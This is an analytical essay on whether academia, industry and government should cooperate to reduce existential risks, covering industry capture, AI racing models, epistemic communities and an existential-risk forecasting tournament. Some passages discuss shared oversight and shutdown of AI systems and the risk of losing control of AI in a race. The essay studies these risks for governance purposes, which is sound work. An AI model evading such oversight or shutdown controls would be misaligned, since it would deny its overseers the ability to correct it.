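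The diagnosis is more convincing than the inference that cooperation is the remedy. Currie concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Scientists ordinarily discard bad guesses by testing them, but few tests are possible for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a bolder field might mainly produce more bad guesses. Experiments are needed to determine whether groups that mix disciplines and sectors judge such risks better.

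Partners from other sectors would also be unlikely to make research more adventurous. Currie lists centralised funding and explicit criteria for success among the causes of caution, and companies and ministries often bring both. The reinsurer Amlin, for example, paid Oxford to study an insurance problem.

### What each sector lacks

The third argument is that no sector can reduce a risk alone if doing so requires academia's expertise, industry's technology and government's power to compel.

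Yang and Sandberg (2023) observe in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* that the response to a pandemic depends on scientists' research, governments' policies and the daily habits of millions of people. Laboratories have no authority to close airports, and governments that close them still need someone to develop a vaccine.

Even when one sector has what another needs, the two may misunderstand each other. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote Claire Craig, who has written about how British officials communicate risk, as saying that politicians worry about failing to act when they should have, while scientists worry about reporting a finding that turns out to be wrong. A scientist may therefore stay silent until the evidence is firm, even though a minister would have preferred an uncertain warning a year earlier. Regular contact could help them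 agree on when a warning is worth giving.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how technical research might reduce the risk of extinction, AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) argue more specifically that institutions which govern a powerful AI system together are less likely to take a terrible risk. One reason is that they can pool their knowledge and catch each other's mistakes. Another is that if one institution is willing to endanger the public for a goal of its own, such as a political agenda, the others have reason to object because they may be harmed and don't share the goal.

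Suppose two institutions must both approve an AI system before anyone uses it, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous system 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous system only 1 percent of the time. Critch and Krueger add that shared control could discourage races between developers. A company that already has a say over a system has less reason to rush out a rival.

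Each sector lacks something, but this does not show that they should become partners. A government that needs a company's data can require it by law, and an inspector can enter a factory without joining a research project with its owner.

Closeness between sectors can also cause failures. Avin, Wintle and colleagues discuss the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved between the regulator and the companies. Industry and government had plenty of contact, but the regulator was not independent enough to insist on safety. The argument for combining sectors is therefore strongest where no government can compel what it needs, for instance because the company is abroad or officials do not yet know what to ask for.

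### Acting early

A developer can usually change a design more easily than a product that millions of people already use, but at the design stage outsiders may not know that the technology exists. The fourth argument is that if safeguards are easiest to add early, when only developers know what is coming, then governments and academics have to work with developers before there is anything to regulate.

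Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh want the right experts, and a suitable range of other perspectives, involved at every stage of a technology's development. Yang and Sandberg cite research showing that regulation changes far more slowly than technology, so officials who wait for a finished product may always act too late. Critch and Krueger propose that engineers and institutions develop AI systems together with the means of governing them. For example, engineers could design a system to take instructions from several parties, or let any member of an oversight committee start shutting it down. Such features might be hard to add once businesses depend on a system with only one owner.

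The claim that early safeguards cost less than late ones is plausible, but Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give no figures for it, and early safeguards can still cost more in total if many technologies need them. Suppose that an early safeguard costs 1 million dollars and a late one 10 million, but only one new technology in twenty turns out to be dangerous. Protecting all twenty early would cost 20 million dollars, twice as much as waiting and fixing the dangerous one. But if the danger becomes apparent only in a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, a late safeguard is impossible. The argument is therefore much stronger for existential risks than for ordinary ones, provided that people can guess early on which safeguard they will need.

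Cooperation also depends on developers sharing what they know. Currie points out that researchers and funders can quickly abandon a technology that gets a bad reputation, so a scientist who raises the alarm may harm the whole field as well as their own career. The people best placed to give an early warning therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and inviting them to a workshop does little to change that.

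### What advocates concede

Critch and Krueger warn that institutions working together may not make better decisions than they would separately. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and entanglement between their operations can cause unexpected errors. Partners can also collude to gain power over competitors or the public, which is why competition law restricts some of the agreements that safety might require. When several institutions share responsibility for a danger, each may also leave it to the others.

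Contact with outsiders may weaken groupthink, in which members of a group bend their beliefs to fit the prevailing view, inside each institution. But if the institutions come to see themselves as one large group, they may all adopt the same mistaken belief. Suppose two institutions must both approve an AI system, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous one. The chance that both approve it is 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they always make the same mistakes. In that case, the second approval may reassure people but does not reduce the risk.

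Research on groups gives this worry some support. Yang and Sandberg report that exchanging views improved group judgements in some experiments and worsened them in others, because people who copy one another no longer contribute separate information. Currie describes a model by Kevin Zollman in which scientists repeatedly choose between two options without knowing which is better. When each scientist can see fewer of the others' results, the group is more likely to keep exploring both options.

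Advocates also accept that good intentions and varied expertise may not be enough to choose the right action. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss research into artificially cooling the planet, which could plausibly either reduce or increase existential risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas add that imperfect advice can do harm, for instance when an apparently easy solution stops people from doing work that is still needed.

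Structured elicitation can preserve some independence at a two-day workshop by having participants give their first scores privately. Independence is much harder to keep in the closest forms of cooperation, which require institutions to share staff, money and a model of the problem.

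## The objection that industry partners distort the work

A researcher who depends on a company for money, data or a future job has a reason to avoid findings that would hurt it. Critics of cooperation therefore argue that people who study or regulate a dangerous technology should keep their distance from the companies that make it. Even if every researcher is honest, a company can bias the published evidence in its favor by choosing which of them get its money and data.

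The objection is more serious for existential risks than for ordinary products. Tobacco companies delayed action on smoking for decades, but independent scientists could keep collecting evidence because people kept smoking and falling ill. Nobody could correct a mistaken reassurance about extinction by collecting evidence after the harm occurred.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that improves a law by giving officials accurate information has influenced policy without capturing it.

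### Tobacco and medicine

In 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the companies then set up a research council with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. By 1986, the council could point to more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 published papers.

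Most of the tobacco companies' research money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for research linking lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was sound, and the companies benefited from funding it. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported. The companies' motives became public only through litigation in the 1990s.

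Tobacco is an extreme case, and medicine provides better measurements because researchers can compare thousands of trials with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international reviewer of medical evidence, pooled results from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the review, a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in the sponsored studies.

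| Outcome | Ratio | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding (hiding who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

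If half of the studies without industry sponsorship found a product effective, about 64 percent of the industry-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Part of this could have an innocent explanation, since companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. The reviewers also found sponsored studies no worse on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. Someone who checked only a trial's methods would therefore usually miss the problem, which probably lies in earlier choices, such as what to compare the product with, or later ones, such as which trials to publish.

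### How companies can shape research and regulation

Funding gives a company influence over which questions researchers ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company pays researchers whose methods already tend to produce answers it likes, then doesn't interfere with their work. For example, makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats supported scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and those scientists often became leading figures in the field. Companies can also pay for research that is true but distracting, as Coca-Cola has done by funding extensive work on the link between obesity and a lack of exercise.

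Control of data can matter even more, because in digital technology the company being studied often owns nearly all the data. Four laboratories in a project with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were to receive data on teenage users but could not ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own staff had already found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. Without data on content, the outside researchers could not have found this harm, however carefully they worked.

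Companies also decide what their own scientists may publish. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, and the company kept the findings to itself. Technology companies generally require their researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements and review their papers before release. Google's public relations staff told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Companies can have commercial reasons for secrecy too, since publishing a method helps competitors.

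People who move between sectors take their contacts and loyalties with them. Wei and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI law that would have benefited the company. An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on a company years before joining it.

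The study of existential risk has its own ties to industry. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. By November 2026, after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, his estimated fortune was more than $20 billion. He therefore has a large stake in a company that the two organisations he co-founded may need to criticise, since both assess the dangers of AI. He has mostly argued in public against that financial interest. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in 2025 a call to prohibit AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. However, we cannot tell from his statements whether either organisation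 would have studied AI companies differently without the connection.

Voluntary standards are the last mechanism. A company that publishes its own safety rules gives lawmakers a model, and perhaps a reason to delay legislation. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House that year had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want their existing practices made law, since only their competitors would then have to spend more.

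Cooperative bodies can serve the same purpose. In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, which also admitted universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a human rights organisation, later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes, though this is only one former member's judgement.

### The evidence on AI

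Abdalla and Abdalla examined the finances of 267 computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding sources they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had received such funding.

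The figures show how common company funding is, but not how it affects research. The 118 professors without usable information might have more or fewer ties, and if they are counted as having none, the first share falls to 29 percent. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 had received company money, also 58 percent, so the figures do not suggest that companies were singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot show intent, because no litigation has exposed technology companies' files as it did the tobacco companies'. They also acknowledge that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, since many people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

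Industry still directly funds only a small share of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998 and 9 percent in 2022, while public and non-profit bodies remained the main funders. But companies also do their own research, and other scientists cite it heavily. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. The companies had written fewer than half as many papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, but those papers had received about 50 percent more citations.

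Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes problems that arise once people use AI, such as misinformation, medical errors and manipulation. About 4 percent of company papers dealt with these problems, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The difference is small for so strong a charge, and it suggests that universities neglect these problems almost as much. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. They concentrated on testing models before release and making them behave as intended, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to both commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk. If that is right, industry has pulled some research towards existential risk rather than away from it.

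In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. The companies may have steered research towards users' behaviour and away from their products, as critics fear, or they may have backed researchers who already preferred to study users. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

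Evidence on regulators is thinner and more mixed. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and influence through academics in 10. Even so, most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, rather than strict rules designed to keep out new competitors.

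Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They read 100 news articles published around the time of the negotiations over the European AI law and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But a company can make that claim without getting what it wants, and journalists tend to report conflict, so the count is better evidence of what companies try than of what they achieve.

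Companies seem less likely than critics feared to distort the work by overwhelming officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study did not cover private meetings, where a company need not cite anything.

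### What distance would cost

If academics cut all ties with industry, outsiders could not check the systems that matter most. A company can use a new AI model internally before anyone else knows what it can do. Abdalla and Abdalla want ties between academics and industry severely reduced, but they admit that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also reject an absolute barrier in their 2025 paper.

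Independent researchers also make mistakes when their information is poor. Those who collect posts through a social media company's official channel must usually delete any that the company has removed, so they underestimate how much harmful material there was. Researchers who study AI failures often have to rely on cases reported in the press, which may differ from the failures nobody noticed.

Excluding AI companies would not make a regulator neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health services and universities, all of which could press a central regulator to protect them. Academics may therefore have a conflict of interest too.

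### Safeguards and how they have performed

Journals rely mainly on disclosure, but authors often do not disclose their ties. In the 2026 study of social media research, 49 percent of the articles had a link to industry that the journals' rules covered, but only 20 percent disclosed any link. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a link the rules covered. Editors with industry ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published articles mentioned this. Better compliance would help readers judge the work, but it might not make the work less biased. Most reports of medical trials name their funders, and sponsored trials still have more favourable results.

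Publishing a study's plan in advance is supposed to stop researchers from changing it to suit the results. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, compared 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 percent of trials with a full protocol available and 84 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign that making the protocol available led to fewer results in the sponsor's favour.

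Meta and a group of academics also registered their plans before studying Facebook's effects on the 2020 American election. One of their papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, some of which reduced that content during the study. The journal's reviewers had not known about these measures. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer publicly called this arrangement "independence by permission" but had no power to change it.

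The right to publish without a company's approval does little to protect research if the company still controls the data. After a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that independent academics would study social media and elections and publish without needing Facebook's approval. The researchers waited almost two years for the data. After several papers had come out, they learned that the data omitted nearly half of the relevant users, apparently by mistake.

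Some evidence from medicine supports pooling money from several sources. Among the trials Siena and colleagues examined, results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, and 80 percent is still high. The tobacco companies also pooled their money and appointed respectable scientists to advise on its use, but company lawyers kept control of the grants. A pooled fund therefore needs people independent of the donors to choose the projects.

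Legally required access would address the largest weakness of the other safeguards, because a company could no longer choose its examiners or withdraw when it disliked their findings. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a basis for such access to the largest online platforms, but in October 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the results. For AI, Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme, which has not yet been tested, that would give approved academics limited samples of usage data, accredited auditors more data, and regulators the power to demand the rest. Companies and researchers who take part would receive legal protection.

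Such a law would also need officials who know what to ask for. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who recognise their ignorance ask the dominant technology companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the advice they give. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend paying for technical expertise inside government and giving other groups earlier access to policymaking. One of their interviewees thought the most important stage might be before a law is drafted, when the best-connected companies can influence what it will cover.

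## The objection that incentives and state power decide the outcome

Another group of critics argues that governments and companies often know well enough that a technology is dangerous, and take the risk because they would lose more than they gained by holding back. If so, more expertise would change little, even if no company took part in the research, because a minister can understand and believe the advice and still have good reasons to ignore it.

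### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment doesn't leave less for others. A lower risk of human extinction fits the definition, since a country that pays for it protects everyone on Earth.

In a hypothetical world of twenty equal countries, a precaution costs the country that takes it 1 billion dollars and spares the world 10 billion dollars of expected harm, spread evenly. That country saves itself only 500 million dollars, so it ends up 500 million worse off. If all twenty took the precaution, each would spend 1 billion and avoid 10 billion of expected harm. Every country would prefer that to no country taking it, but each would do better still by letting the other nineteen pay.

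*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) observes that the benefits of using a new technology are often private while the risks spread widely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country's AI rules may fail to protect even its own citizens.

The problem is worse when precautions would also benefit future people, who cannot pay for them or vote today. Suppose that nine tenths of the 10 billion dollars of harm would fall on later generations. A precaution would then save people alive today 1 billion dollars, exactly what it costs, so even twenty countries acting together would have no selfish reason to pay for it.

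This explains why countries spend too little on safety, but not why they would spend nothing. A country of 300 million people that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 300 of its own citizens on average. That could justify a large budget even if the government cared about nobody else.

### Why rivals race

The incentives are worse when carelessness also brings a prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, before arguing against it. Each of two states ranks the possible outcomes in this order:

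1. It races and the other holds back.
2. Both hold back.
3. Both race.
4. It holds back and the other races.

Racing is the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get their third choice, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two governments discuss it at a conference and agree on every fact, they will still race because of how they rank the outcomes.

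Companies can face the same problem. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one AI company cuts its safety testing, the others come under pressure to match it. All of them end up in about the same relative positions, but with less safety than any of them wanted. The leading companies' refusal to pause in 2023 fits this account, though some may have thought a pause unnecessary.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to what their opponent had just done and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The players risked very little, so this is weak evidence of how presidents would behave. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about officials, who might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag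 behind a rival.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then builds its AI successfully with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

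A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. The outcome depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

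| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this |

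The formula for teams that know nothing comes from weighing two small effects. If a team gives up a little safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But giving up that safety also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams turn out to have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 30 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could score 1.0 by dropping all precautions. To stay ahead, it can set its safety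 no higher than 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Public information would reduce the risk if the gap in capability were wide. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.5, the leader could see that its rival could not catch up and choose complete safety, whereas it would accept a 10 percent risk if it knew only its own capability. The top row of the next table averages over every pair of capabilities, and the other rows apply the same formulas to different races.

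| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more information about capabilities usually raises the risk, but when µ and e are both low, two teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than two that each know only their own. Lower enmity reduces the risk wherever a risk exists. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects, so cooperation has a role even in this model. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder that trust.

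### Which assumptions produce the result

In this model even the smallest lead guarantees a win, which is why a close race is so dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. In one of its simulations, with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information if a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning, and safer if the chance is lower.

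Their historical examples suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind in space and led them to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

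In the original model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance during its own tests, each state's precautions partly benefit its rival, so both take fewer. This is the public-goods problem again, and it can halve each side's precautions when there is maximum enmity, equal responsibility for safety and no information about capabilities.

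The most important assumption for cooperation is that everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is and how hard it is to make safe. Information about who is ahead is harmful. A discovery that made precautions easier would weaken the reason to skip them, and proof that the danger was worse than people thought might do the same. A conference that only shares knowledge could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what participants tell each other.

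It may be hard for a laboratory to share what it knows about a hazard without also revealing how advanced its research is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped people fix the flaws, but it also showed rivals what Anthropic could build. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that must decide whether to publish proof of a hazard. A rival that sees the warning learns that the hazard is real, which is a reason for caution, and that the laboratory may well be ahead, which is a reason to hurry. In the model, laboratories with more advanced research lose more if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

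In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely if a laboratory's only reward for issuing one is a smaller chance of suffering that accident itself. The laboratory would stay silent if it expected the warning to make its rival rush, adding more risk than the repairs removed. Outside payments for reporting can remove this guarantee, because a laboratory might then publish a warning that does more harm than good.

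### Rules, inspection and penalties

People who hold this view conclude that binding rules, verification and penalties matter more than bringing experts together, because a workshop doesn't change what a country saves by skipping a precaution or the fine for skipping it. In the example of twenty countries, skipping the precaution saves a country 500 million dollars. If inspectors catch half of the countries that skip it, any fine above 1 billion dollars makes taking the precaution cheaper.

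Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, compared the tasks that international bodies could perform for AI. They thought building expert consensus would help make AI development safer. But the only tasks they marked as clearly useful for managing the risks of rivalry between states were monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computer chips. They also expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

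Sharing knowledge can be an incentive if it comes with conditions. Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both countries gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

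But there is no world government that can fine a great power. States have to agree to the rules that bind them, and if their interests are fixed and favour racing, they will refuse. Anyone who recommends a treaty therefore needs to explain why states would come to want one.

### The reply that experts can change what states want

The theory of epistemic communities, networks of experts who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whose advice states may adopt, offers an explanation. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a journal issue on the subject, gives the standard definition, in which members also share values, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Unlike an interest group, Haas argues, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about causes.

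A prisoner's dilemma requires each state to know how it ranks the outcomes. Haas argues that on technical matters officials often do not know this. They may not know what a chemical does to the ozone layer, or whether a new weapon makes an attack more likely. After a crisis or a scientific discovery, they turn to experts to explain the causes and effects, and use those explanations to work out their country's interest. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international organisations, their ideas can outlast the crisis.

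Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applies the theory to nuclear weapons. American strategists argued that missile defences, which a threatened country would naturally want, could make war more likely, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. According to Adler, the American government adopted the strategists' ideas as its basis for negotiation. The ideas also spread to the Soviet Union, whose scientists met Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, and the two governments built them into their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

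Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on a similar change of mind. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the rival more likely to race. If leaders came to believe this, they might prefer mutual restraint to racing while the rival holds back. Each state would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so the main task would be for each to reassure the other.

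Haas concedes that the distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow experts. Leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. New knowledge can also end cooperation, as it did in talks on international commodity trade, which collapsed after research suggested that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, lists the conditions under which earlier scholars expected experts to be persuasive, including a new or complex issue, leaders who are unhappy with existing policy, access to all the top decision-makers and respected quantitative data. Cross adds that experts who agree among themselves are likely to have more influence. Existential risks are new and complex, but good data are scarce, and AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe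 is likely. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect experts to influence policy on AI than on mirror bacteria, about which a group of leading biologists has taken a common position.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views allow for governments that consult experts and then sign treaties. They differ in what else should happen.

| What to look at | If incentives decide | If experts change what states want |
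|---|---|---|
| When policy changes | After a change in costs, profits or the balance of power | After the experts' explanation arrives, even if costs and power stay the same |
| Countries with similar interests but different access to experts | They adopt similar policies | Countries where the experts are active move earlier or go further |
| The details of an agreement | They match what the strongest states already wanted | They match the experts' theory, even where a strong state had wanted something else |
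| What happens when cheating becomes profitable | States cheat unless they expect a penalty | Some states keep to the agreement anyway |

Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert network was active with those where it was not, and studying policy before, during and after its activity. Haas also recommends using early publications to establish what the experts believed, and identifying the realistic policies that their influence ruled out.

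The main difficulty is that leaders choose their advisers. A government that has already decided to give up a weapon may appoint scientists who oppose the weapon, and the policy will then match their advice even though the advice changed nothing. The most informative cases are those in which a government gave up something valuable because experts told it something unwelcome, and no new payment or threat explains the decision.

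## Does mixing disciplines give better knowledge of extreme risks?

A group with varied expertise might notice dangers that a single discipline would miss, or estimate risks more accurately. Its members might also come to agree, which would help officials who now get conflicting advice. The most direct test so far, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, mainly tested accuracy and agreement. It provided little evidence that discussion settles disagreements about these risks.

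### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, biological risks, climate change or nuclear weapons. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

The term "superforecaster" comes from an earlier contest that American intelligence agencies sponsored. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the winning team recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2 percent in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these people stayed accurate two years in a row, whereas lucky guessers would have slipped back towards the average.

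The 2022 tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's explanations and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to receive the reward. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, and the organisers did this for questions that ran beyond 2030. Someone who understands a debate should score well, but someone who only knows the other contestants might too.

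A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a report that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
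| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war when the gap is measured in percentage points. The gaps are similar as ratios, with the experts' estimate of extinction risk about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so their general view of how fragile the world is may affect their estimates as much as their knowledge of any one technology.

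Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, as the risk of an embarrassing result receded into the future. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

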